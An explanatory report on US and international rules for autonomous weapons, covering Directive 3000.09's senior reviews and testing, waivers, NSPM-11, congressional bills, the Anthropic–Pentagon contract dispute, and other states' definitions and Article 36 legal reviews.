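Much of the worry about targeting software is that people approve its suggestions too readily. CSIS's formal definition would not cover those cases, because it applies only where no human operator intervenes. Just Security more modestly asks the Pentagon to state where AI agents that plan operations and propose courses of action fit into its categories. That seems the better starting point, perhaps with separate rules for tools that advise people.

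### The two reviews

For weapons that need senior review, the first approval comes before formal development. In a major programme, formal development starts at "Milestone B", the decision to begin engineering the product. In smaller programmes, it starts after the preliminary design review. According to Horowitz, the directive does not limit prototyping before then, so a service could build and fly a version of the desert munition before any reviewer had seen the proposal.

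Three officials must approve the weapon at each of its two reviews. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior US military officer, take part in both. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering in the first review and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment in the second. The Deputy Secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

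| What the officials verify | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of it in planning and use | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, its interface, doctrine and training allow it |
| Limits of time and place | The design keeps to them, or the weapon stops or asks for input | No separate check |
| Risks to non-targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for them | No separate check |
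| Failures and tampering | The design addresses them | Safeguards are in place, along with monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Training and interface | No separate check | Operators and commanders have adequate training, and trained operators can readily understand the interface |
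| AI ethics principles | Plans exist to follow them | Deployment and use will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a legal review |

Officials mostly examine designs and plans in the first review and evidence in the second. The check on non-targets is an exception. Scharre calls it an important addition because much of the concern about autonomous weapons is that they will attack something other than the intended target. For the desert munition, reviewers would ask how it avoids weather radars and what happens to people near an emitter. Test results should help answer both questions by the second review, but the directive does not require officials to compare those results with the assumptions they accepted in the first.

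Every weapon under the directive needs a legal review, including those exempt from senior review. Lawyers must consider all applicable domestic and international law, particularly the law of war, and the Pentagon's General Counsel coordinates the work for weapons in senior review. According to Horowitz, a weapon that no one could use lawfully would fail, as it would under the rules for any other weapon. The lawyers assess the weapon and its intended use, but they can't determine in advance whether a particular commander's choice of search area will be lawful.

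An Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group prepares the issues for the officials who approve or reject weapons, but it can't make those decisions itself. Its members come from the policy, acquisition, research, legal, AI and operational testing offices and from the Joint Staff, and all must be federal employees or serving military personnel. The group also advises the services on whether a weapon needs review. According to Scharre, it was not clear before 2023 where to go with that question. But the group gives this advice only on request, so a programme office that has already decided its weapon is exempt need not consult it.

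Accounts differ on how demanding the review is. *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (Kahn, 2023) reports that some Pentagon leaders saw the original review as a bureaucratic barrier to autonomous weapons. *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment* (Klare, 2023) describes the new version as a road map, since designers who methodically check off the requirements can expect approval. Horowitz, whose office rewrote the directive, takes a similar view, calling the review "a simple checklist" based on existing rules.

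If so, the review mainly adds scrutiny by officials outside the service that wants the weapon. This could be valuable, because a service that has spent years on a weapon has reasons to accept weak evidence. But the directive gives the officials no numerical limits to apply, such as a maximum rate of attacks on the wrong object. It makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Until those exist, two sets of officials could reach different decisions from the same test results.

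Horowitz's examples suggest that approval would be easiest for weapons that target enemy ships or aircraft. Developers could more readily show that a weapon accurately identifies these targets than that it can judge whether an individual person is a combatant. An autonomous tank would be among the hardest weapons to test, because it could encounter so many different situations and targets.

### Testing before fielding

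The quality of the second review depends on the tests behind it. The directive requires developmental and operational tests for both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. In developmental tests, engineers look for faults while they can still change the design. In operational tests, military users try the weapon in conditions close to those of war. The 2023 edition applies these requirements no matter how the Pentagon buys the weapon, including through fast-track routes that normally involve less central oversight.

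Tests must include an opposing team that adapts, as a real enemy would. In a first trial, the desert munition might ignore a simple decoy. The team would then study how the munition searches and build a better decoy, or place a real radar next to something the munition must not hit. A weapon that passes a fixed test may fail this one.

The directive also calls for "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behavior that nobody programmed and that arises when parts of a system interact. Suppose engineers program a group of munitions so that no two attack the same radar. If jamming garbles the messages between them, each might register a radar as already targeted, and the whole group might fly past it. Each munition would be working as designed, so testing one alone would not reveal the problem.

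Testers also repeatedly attack the weapon's software and networks to see whether they withstand intrusion. If the weapon uses AI, testers must confirm that the AI is robust and that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data. Software changes made after the weapon is fielded can require further tests.

Detailed procedures are in separate documents. The Defense Department's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems and live-fire testing, which examines how weapons and their targets stand up to real munitions. The manual took effect on 9 December 2024, and no later edition appears to have replaced it. A Defense Department guidebook (2025) covers the earlier stage, developmental testing of autonomous systems, and includes a section on Directive 3000.09.

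The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation issued the manual and plays a large part in making the tests credible. The director's office oversees the standards for operational tests, approves test plans for major programmes and judges whether the weapons it oversees have met the standards. It also has a representative on the working group.

The Pentagon's budget request in 2026 would cut this office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It is unclear whether Congress has accepted the cut. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would give the office the added job of ensuring that these weapons work as expected against adaptive adversaries. With a third of its budget, the office would probably have to test fewer weapons, test them less thoroughly or rely more on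 the services' own results.

The committee's draft would also write the senior review into law and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Reviewers could use the repository to check a new weapon for problems found in earlier ones. Another clause would require systems to allow human supervision and include a way to intervene or stop them. The desert munition would probably not meet that requirement, because no one can reach it after launch.

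### How many weapons have gone through review

No weapon appears to have gone through senior review in the first decade of the policy. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". In 2022 Horowitz confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*.

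Breaking Defense concluded from the 2019 statement that either no proposed weapon had the features that trigger a review, or any that did had received a waiver. Alternatively, the services may have avoided proposing weapons that needed a review. Scharre and Horowitz describe confusion inside the Pentagon, where many people believed that the directive banned autonomous weapons, and those who knew better did not necessarily know how to request a review. The absence of reviews is therefore weak evidence of how strict a review would have been.

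The Pentagon has mostly declined to answer questions about these reviews since the 2023 edition of the directive. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials would not discuss the review of any particular weapon and gave no explicit reason. But one senior expert on autonomy told the outlet in August 2023 that "we have started that process" and that the details were not unclassified. This could mean that a weapon was under review, or only that staff had begun using the new procedures.

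In June 2026 the department was still "largely unforthcoming" about reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Congress may know more, because the law requires an annual report to the defence committees on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Just Security found no reports that the United States had deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, but also no official statement that it had not.

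The number of weapons that need senior review may soon rise. The Pentagon set up its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in late 2025 with $225 million, and the 2027 budget request sought roughly $54 billion for it, according to CSIS. Much of that money could go to drones that are exempt from review because they are unarmed, semi-autonomous or covered by another exemption. But each new weapon that isn't exempt must go before three of the department's busiest officials and then pass a second review before fielding.

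## Who can waive or change the US requirements

Suppose a war begins and a commander wants the desert munition within weeks, before senior officials have reviewed it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense could waive the review, or the Pentagon could rewrite the directive so that the munition no longer needed one. The president could order such a rewrite. Congress could pass a law to prevent the rewrite, but its laws on Directive 3000.09 have so far mainly required reports and left the directive's content to the Pentagon.

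### Waivers and rewrites inside the Pentagon

The fastest way to relax the requirements is a waiver. In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can set aside the senior review, so that one official decides instead of three. The rest of the directive still applies, so a weapon would still need a legal review, realistic tests and trained operators, but the three officials would not check the results before units received it.

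The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* now requires the Secretary of Defense to notify Congress's defence committees in writing within 30 days of each waiver. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last. It must be unclassified, although the Secretary can add a classified annex, and the section does not require the Pentagon to publish it.

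This is a modest check. The 30 days start when the Pentagon issues the waiver, so a unit could use the munition before any member of Congress knew about it. The committees cannot veto the waiver, and the law sets no maximum duration. The check probably has the most effect on the Deputy Secretary, who has to give a written reason knowing that legislators will read it.

Section 1061 requires that Congress be notified of waivers, but not of exemptions. A programme office that treats its weapon as exempt from senior review must record why. A service in a hurry therefore has a reason to look for an exemption first, and the loosely worded exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles would be an obvious candidate.

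Section 1061 applies to Directive 3000.09 "or any successor directive", so the Pentagon can't escape the duty by renumbering the policy. But if a new edition moved the review, and the power to waive it, into a separate document, a Pentagon lawyer could argue that a waiver under that document was not a waiver under the directive. Congress could close this gap with a short amendment.

The department can also speed up approvals without changing the directive. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, issued guidance in November 2026 meant to shorten the approval processes for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons. Many of these weapons would be exempt from senior review anyway, if they have a supervising operator and defend a base or a crewed ship. The ordinary approval process is the main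 check on those weapons before fielding, so shortening it could matter more than changing the directive.

Rewriting the policy takes longer than granting a waiver, but it affects every weapon. It requires only a signature and a report to Congress, with no vote or public consultation. This formal protection is weak, but the policy has been fairly stable in practice. The requirement for appropriate levels of human judgment dates from 2012 and remained in place through changes of president in 2017, 2021 and 2025.

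Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 rewrite, told NOTUS that he was not greatly worried about another update, because the military could be trusted to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys. This is partly right, since commanders don't want munitions that hit the wrong things, but reliability is only part of what the directive protects. A munition that always finds and hits radars is reliable even if the commander who released it never asked what was next to the radars.

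### The president's order to update the directive

President Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. The White House memorandum ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review of the directive every year. Three months after the deadline, no new edition appears to be public, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon missed the deadline or issued an update without releasing it.

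An unpublished edition would bind commanders as a public one does. The defence committees may know whether one exists, because the Pentagon must report changes to them. Some details could stay secret in any case, since NSPM-11 also called for a classified annex on sensitive national security issues within the same 90 days. The January 2023 edition is therefore the best available guide to US policy, though it may be incomplete.

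The memorandum gives little detail on what the update should contain. The Pentagon is to adopt AI deliberately and without undercutting the chain of command, and the update must fit the memorandum's general policy on AI. That policy directs agencies to eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, which could justify trimming the senior review, but it also requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, which could justify new conditions.

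"Controllable" means that people can monitor a system's operation and results and "take corrective action as needed". No one can monitor or correct the desert munition after launch. If the Pentagon copied this definition into the directive and applied it to each attack, the munition would fail a test that it can pass under the 2023 text.

I would not expect so strict a reading, however, and neither should a contractor planning a weapon.

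The definition covers all AI, including office software, and does not specify who takes the corrective action or when. It may not cover the munition if the seeker matches signals against a fixed library without using AI.

The memorandum defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals, so software cannot be part of it. The phrase is probably also aimed at suppliers. NSPM-11 requires that no company be able to block, disable, degrade or secretly alter an AI system on which US forces depend, and it was issued three months after the Pentagon broke with one of its AI suppliers.

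EPIC, a civil liberties group, called the memorandum's references to constitutional rights and privacy lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). It is too early to judge the memorandum's effect on autonomous weapons, which depends on the wording of an update that no one outside government appears to have seen.

In June a Defense Department official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". This misdescribes the 2023 text, which allows weapons that select and engage targets without further human input, but it may accurately describe what US forces do in practice. Requiring a human operator in the loop would be a much bigger change than any change NSPM-11 calls for.

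Annual reviews of the policy would replace a cycle of up to ten years. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, gave the best reason for them when he told NOTUS that innovation can make a policy on this technology outdated within six months. But weapons take years to develop, so a munition could pass its first review under one edition of the policy and face different conditions at its second. Each annual review would also be an opportunity to weaken a requirement that has become inconvenient.

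A later president could easily replace the memorandum, just as it replaced President Biden's National Security Memorandum-25 after about 19 months. It also creates no rights enforceable in court.

### Reports to Congress and the 2027 defence bill

Only another law can repeal a statute, so a rule that Congress enacts is harder to remove than one in a directive or memorandum. The rules it has enacted mostly require information to be reported. Section 1066 of the 2025 defence act requires the annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and section 1061 of the 2026 act requires that report to cover legal reviews as well. Neither section stops the Pentagon from approving a weapon.

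In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed going much further. Its draft of the 2027 defence bill would put detailed requirements for these weapons into law, according to the Arms Control Association. The table compares these requirements with those in the 2023 directive.

| Subject | Senate committee's draft | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | Personnel exercise "appropriate levels", and commanders and operators keep ultimate responsibility | The same standard of judgment, also undefined |
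| Intervention | Operators can supervise the system and intervene or end its operation | No general requirement that operators can recall a weapon after launch |
| Fail-safes | Mechanisms let people take manual control | A weapon that cannot keep to its limits stops or asks for input |
| Monitoring | Controllers receive adequate data | The interface gives feedback on the system's status |
| Records | The system keeps the data and logic behind target selection | Relevant personnel can audit the technology |
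| Incidents | A repository collects failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | No shared repository |

The requirement for records would be hard for some weapons to meet. The desert munition destroys itself when it attacks and has no radio link, so any record of why it chose a particular radar would be lost. Its designers could add a transmitter, or a recorder that survives the explosion. Otherwise investigators would have only the settings from before launch, which show what the munition was set to look for but not why it selected that emitter.

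In the draft, the committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's embrace of autonomous weapons and urged it to "maximize uses" of the technology. Its only absolute ban was on using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to also ban using AI to target nuclear weapons.

Support was partly bipartisan. The text largely follows a bill from two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the committee's Republican majority accepted into its draft. It also includes much of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, who wanted to ensure that humans retain authority over lethal force, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. A separate bill from Senator Adam Schiff, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would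 set design and safety requirements for both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons.

Horowitz is relaxed about the directive, but he told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by writing into law that humans are central to decisions about force. That seems right for the broad principle, which is unlikely to go out of date. The case for legislating technical details such as manual control is less clear, because manual control would suit a slow unmanned ship better than a gun that has seconds to stop a missile. Congress could put the principle and the duty to keep records in statute and leave the design rules to a directive that the Pentagon can revise.

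The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text of a compromise bill on 8 December 2026. Negotiators based it on the committee's June version and the version the House passed on 22 July. The compromise bill authorises $1.141 trillion and sets no limits on the US war with Iran, according to The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026). To become law, it has to pass both chambers and then go to the president.

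The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the compromise bill's formal name, has several provisions on autonomy, including one on standards for networked, autonomous weapons against small drones and another on autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels. Neither is evidence that the June rules on human judgment, intervention and records survived the negotiations. Those rules remain a committee's proposal unless they appear in the enacted law, and confirming that requires checking the law itself rather than accounts of the June draft.

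### The dispute with Anthropic

An AI supplier can try to set its own limits by contract. Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. The dates below come mainly from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog's summary of the court's opinion, and Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

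| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Anthropic signs a $200 million contract with the Pentagon |
| January 2026 | Hegseth directs the department to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth meets Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and demands that the company accept such a term by 27 February |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally determines that using Claude in the department's systems is a significant supply chain risk |
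| 6 March | The department's Chief Information Officer orders the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| August | A federal judge in California rules a parallel designation unlawful |
| 25 September | A federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upholds the Pentagon's other designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |

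The disagreement was more about future uses than current ones. Claude was already part of military work, and NOTUS reported that it helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US campaign against Iran. Anthropic's prohibition concerned using Claude to choose and attack targets without people, not to help people plan attacks.

The Pentagon holds that the government should decide how its forces use a tool. The official who spoke to NOTUS placed responsibility for lawful use on the operator and the chain of command, not on the software. A supplier does not answer to voters or commanders, and a unit that relies on a model in combat needs to know that the model will keep working. NSPM-11 has since made this position general policy. It directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its principles, but allows waivers of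 up to a year.

Anthropic refused because it was concerned that the Pentagon could use its products for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). No US statute bans autonomous weapons, and the main restrictions are in a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite. A supplier that accepts "any lawful use" therefore accepts whatever later editions of the directive allow. A prohibition in the supplier's own contract would still apply if the policy changed.

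The court argument was mostly about the designation, which lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing functions the department considered authorised and necessary. This is a different worry from the contract term, a prohibition both sides can read before they sign. A customer may not notice a change in a model's behaviour until it refuses a task.

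In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also argues that the Secretary skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. CCIA, a technology industry association, likewise criticised the decision in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for widening what counts as a supply chain risk and leaving contractors less certain of their position.

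The California judge applied a different legal rule and reached the opposite result, finding that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising the Pentagon's views on the use of AI. Both rulings can stand because they concern separate designations.

The full D.C. Circuit does not appear to have decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that it probably would. The prediction rests on the court's reversal of pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018, which is a small basis for a forecast.

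Even a complete victory for Anthropic would do little to secure human supervision of weapons, because the courts are deciding only whether the Pentagon may exclude the company in this way. The Pentagon could still insist on "any lawful use" when it chooses what to buy, and turn to a supplier that accepts the term. Contract limits are therefore the least durable protection, except where a supplier has something the Pentagon badly needs and can't get elsewhere.

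### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon also plans to change who runs its drone programmes. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026). Combatant commands run operations with forces that the armed services recruit, train and equip. The new command would also do some of the services' work, because Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities".

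Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a 30 November memo set the timetable for the command. Project Agincourt, the team building the command, has until the end of December to confer with Congress about the command's proposed powers, including those over acquisition. The Pentagon is to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027.

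Vincent reports that a new combatant command must be authorised by law. The Senate committee's June draft provided for a similar command. The Arms Control Association reported that the draft would mandate a robotics and autonomous systems command, but the committee's own fact sheet, quoted by The Washington Times (2026), described the bill as "permitting" one. If Congress does not act, the memo calls for the Secretary to delegate whatever authorities are already available.

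The change would be clearest in procurement. The memo describes the command's mission as working with industry to build and sustain unmanned systems quickly and at low cost. According to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026), Hegseth had already begun to centralise this work in the summer, when he ordered the creation of a portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. It is not yet clear how that manager and the new command would divide the work.

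Vincent reports no milestones for testing or approving weapons. Under the 2023 directive, officials outside the command would still conduct both senior reviews. A new edition of the directive could change that.

The command could still affect the review indirectly. Officials at the second review examine a weapon's doctrine and training as well as its test results, and the Senate draft would make its version of the command responsible for developing doctrine and for joint training. A command that wanted a weapon quickly would therefore produce part of the evidence that the weapon was ready.

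Combining the roles also has advantages. A headquarters that both buys a munition and plans how units will use it is well placed to ensure that the interface shows what a commander needs to know and that the limits on time and area suit real missions. Today a service may make those choices years before the commander who has to work with them sees the weapon.

The October 2027 deadline leaves little time for new weapons to pass two reviews. The command will probably start with drones that are unarmed, semi-autonomous or otherwise exempt, and with any weapons that officials have already approved. If the command wants the desert munition by October 2027, the Deputy Secretary may have to decide whether the Pentagon's self-imposed deadline counts as an urgent military need.

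## What other armed forces and international bodies require

Few governments have published rules as detailed as the American ones. You can compare national rules by asking what counts as an autonomous weapon, what a person must decide, who approves the weapon, and what obliges the defence ministry to follow its own rule. The desert munition, for example, counts as autonomous under the US directive, but several other governments probably would not classify it that way.

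### The United Kingdom

Britain has no official definition of an autonomous weapon system. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the Ministry of Defence to adopt one. The ministry declined. It had argued that a narrow definition could soon go out of date and hamper international talks.

Without a definition of autonomous weapons, British assurances about them are hard to interpret. POST, which briefs the UK Parliament on science and technology, wrote in 2026 that the country does not currently use lethal autonomous weapons "that act without human interference". But Royal Navy ships carry the Phalanx gun, which is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon under the US directive, so the assurance is true only if it doesn't cover supervised weapons.

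The UK Ministry of Defence's main policy on military AI, *Ambitious, safe, responsible* (June 2022), requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its operating limits beforehand. A British commander who set the desert munition's search area and 40-minute time limit could therefore argue that this was enough involvement.

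The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, quotes the British position as "meaningful human control" exercised through context-appropriate human involvement. The phrase comes from campaigners, many of whom want control over each attack, but the British standard is much closer to the American one. The Cove also quotes "appropriate human oversight" from the ministry's 2024 rules. A commander cannot tell from any of these wordings how much involvement is enough.

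Those rules are in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), published as Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936). AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, an entry in a database of AI policies, lists the five principles that the ministry's AI must follow: human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The publication also covers governance, safety, security and assurance.

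Britain's JSP 936 applies to AI, whereas the US Directive 3000.09 applies to autonomy in weapons. Only JSP 936 therefore covers an office chatbot. The directive covers the desert munition, but JSP 936 might not if the munition's seeker used no AI.

Each main part of the ministry appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who is accountable for how that part applies the rules. Britain does not appear to have a counterpart to the US senior review. Project teams are supposed to assess ethical risks with a toolkit in Part 2 of JSP 936. *Supporting Resources*, part of a guide produced with the ministry's research laboratory, says the public cannot read that toolkit. Outsiders therefore can't tell which risks would stop a project.

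By the ministry's convention, Part 1 of a Joint Service Publication contains direction that staff must follow, and Part 2 contains guidance. JSP 936 therefore binds the ministry much as the directive binds the Pentagon, and the ministry can likewise rewrite it. But Britain seems to have no equivalent of the US laws that require the Pentagon to tell Congress about changes and waivers.

The rules will soon cover more weapons. In *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) report that the government plans to spend more than $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030. In August 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed an agreement that lets Britain train its military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data. Cole and Wilkinson want mandatory testing and more transparency about how the ministry uses AI. Their case for transparency is stronger, because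 JSP 936 already covers assurance but outsiders have little means of checking how strictly the ministry applies it.

The Digital Targeting Web is likely to be an early test. This £1 billion programme will connect "sensors", "deciders" and "effectors" (the weapons) across the armed forces, with the first elements due in 2026. POST describes it as a decision support system for human operators and gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, people at a headquarters confirm that drones are attacking a base and order a jet to shoot them down. In the second, which stops before anyone decides to fire, a drone confirms the position of an enemy tank and the system matches the tank to the best weapon nearby.

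The *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026) lists "Assume automation; prove trust" among its criteria for companies that want to build parts of the web. It calls for processes that run at machine speed, explainable outputs and audit trails that no one can alter. These records would help investigators after a mistaken attack, but would not give a person at headquarters more time to think before approving one.

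### Narrower definitions in France, Germany, China and Russia

France distinguishes between fully and partially autonomous lethal weapons. In April 2021 its defence ethics committee, which advises the armed forces minister, described a fully autonomous weapon as one that can change its own operating rules, including those for engaging targets, beyond the framework set for it. Such a weapon would act without human command assessing the situation. The committee rejected these weapons, partly because they would break the chain of command.

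France accepted partially autonomous weapons. Commanders may let these weapons identify, classify and engage targets within fixed limits. France would probably count the desert munition as partially autonomous, even though it selects its own target, because it cannot change its search area or signal library.

The French committee only gives advice. France does not appear to have published a binding internal rule on who must approve a partially autonomous weapon, or what evidence they need.

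Germany gave an even narrower definition at the UN talks in 2018, describing lethal autonomous weapons as those that completely exclude the human factor from decisions about their use. It also called the ability to learn and develop self-awareness an indispensable attribute of autonomy. No known weapon is self-aware, so a ban based on this definition would have no practical effect.

Germany's 2021 coalition agreement rejected lethal autonomous weapons that are entirely removed from human control, but it was a promise between political parties, and the government that made it left office in 2025. Germany does not appear to have published a binding counterpart to Directive 3000.09. The parliament's budget committee votes on large defence contracts, which gives legislators a chance to refuse a particular weapon, though the committee's job is to control spending.

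In 2022 France, Germany and five other European states jointly proposed at the UN to outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate other weapons with autonomous functions. The regulation would have most of the practical effect, since few armed forces want weapons that no one commands.

China's definition is the narrowest. In a 2018 working paper for the UN talks, it gave lethal autonomous weapons five basic characteristics:

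- they are lethal
- they carry out their whole task without human intervention or control
- no one can terminate them once they have started
- they kill and maim regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets
- they learn from their surroundings and expand their abilities beyond what people expect

If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be banned, China could support a ban and still develop nearly any autonomous weapon that a military would want, because an army has little use for a machine that attacks regardless of the target.

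In a second paper, from 2022, China distinguished "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which have those characteristics, from "acceptable" ones, which people always control and can suspend at any time. The desert munition fits neither group, because it does not learn or attack indiscriminately and no one can suspend it after launch. China's UN papers are diplomatic statements, and no binding rule for the Chinese armed forces appears to be public.

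In 2019, Russia defined autonomous weapon systems as unmanned technical means "other than ordnance" that carry out combat and support missions without any operator involvement. The exception could be large, because Russia could classify a loitering munition as ordnance and so exclude it from the definition, regardless of how it finds its targets.

That would matter for drones like the V2U. Cole and Wilkinson report that in July 2026 a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians, reportedly the first documented case in Ukraine of a weapon killing civilians with no human involvement. The report is some evidence that Russia is using such weapons. "No human involvement" presumably refers to the choice of target, since someone still had to decide to launch the drone.

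Russia has said at the UN talks that each state should choose its own forms of human control. It has also said that in 2022 its defence ministry approved a concept for developing and using weapons with AI. The full text does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell what it requires of a Russian commander or who approves a weapon under it.

### Israel

Israel, which makes the Harpy, does not appear to have published a binding rule on autonomous weapons. At the UN talks it has said that human judgment will always be part of the process. Like the American standard, this statement does not specify whether that judgment must come during an attack or can come long before it.

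The public dispute is mostly about targeting software. According to Cole and Wilkinson, human rights organisations and an independent UN commission accuse Israel of knowingly causing thousands of civilian deaths in Gaza, partly through the reported use of an AI-assisted targeting system called Lavender. Israel denies the allegations. In 2024 the Israeli military said its directives require analysts to examine each proposed target independently, and that its information systems are only tools for them.

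If analysts do this, Lavender is not an autonomous weapon under the US definition, because people select the targets. But the defence depends on directives that outsiders can't read and on how long analysts spend on each target. A published rule would at least show what the military expected of analysts.

### NATO's principles and the Political Declaration

In 2021, NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. It kept them when it revised its AI strategy in 2024. The responsibility and accountability principle calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. Governability, like the Pentagon's "governable" principle, includes being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

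These principles are political commitments and are not legally binding. They apply to AI in general, leave each ally to write its own rules, and do not require anyone to approve a weapon before a member fields it. They are probably most useful in joint operations, where an ally can ask how a partner's system meets principles that both governments have accepted.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy goes into more detail. The United States launched it in February 2023 and issued a revised version that November. More than 50 states have endorsed it, including Britain, France, Germany and Israel, but not China or Russia. It is not legally binding either. Among other things, endorsing states say that they should:

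- conduct legal reviews of military AI
- have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, including weapons
- train personnel to understand a system's limits and avoid relying on it too much
- give each system an explicit, well-defined purpose and test it throughout its life
- build in safeguards, such as the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways

The promise of senior oversight resembles the US review, but the declaration does not specify which officials should do it, or when. A government could comply by having a minister read an annual summary. The declaration also has no inspectors or penalties, so other states and the public can do little more than criticise a government that breaks its promise, and they can do so only if they know what its weapons do.

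### Legal reviews under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, legally requires states that have joined the protocol to review new weapons. When such a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, it must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Britain, France, Germany, China and Russia are parties. The United States and Israel are not, although Pentagon policy requires legal reviews.

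For the desert munition, lawyers would have to ask whether it could distinguish a military radar from a civilian one, and in what surroundings. If it could do so in open desert but not near an airport, they could approve it on condition that commanders used it only in the desert. Their decision would depend heavily on test data, because they cannot judge a seeker's reliability from its specification.

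Article 36 does not require any particular level of human supervision. A weapon that no one can recall may pass review if its users can still comply with the law of war. The article also does not specify who must conduct the review or require the state to publish it. China, Russia and Britain all have the same duty, but outsiders usually can't tell whether any of them has reviewed a particular drone, or how well.

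Deciding what the lawyers should review is also becoming harder. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) warns that the definition adopted in the UN talks could extend reviews to sensors and software that are not weapons in themselves, because they might feed information into an attack.

### The UN expert group's text

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2023 its member states asked a group of government experts to draw up "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". That wording left open whether the result would be a treaty.

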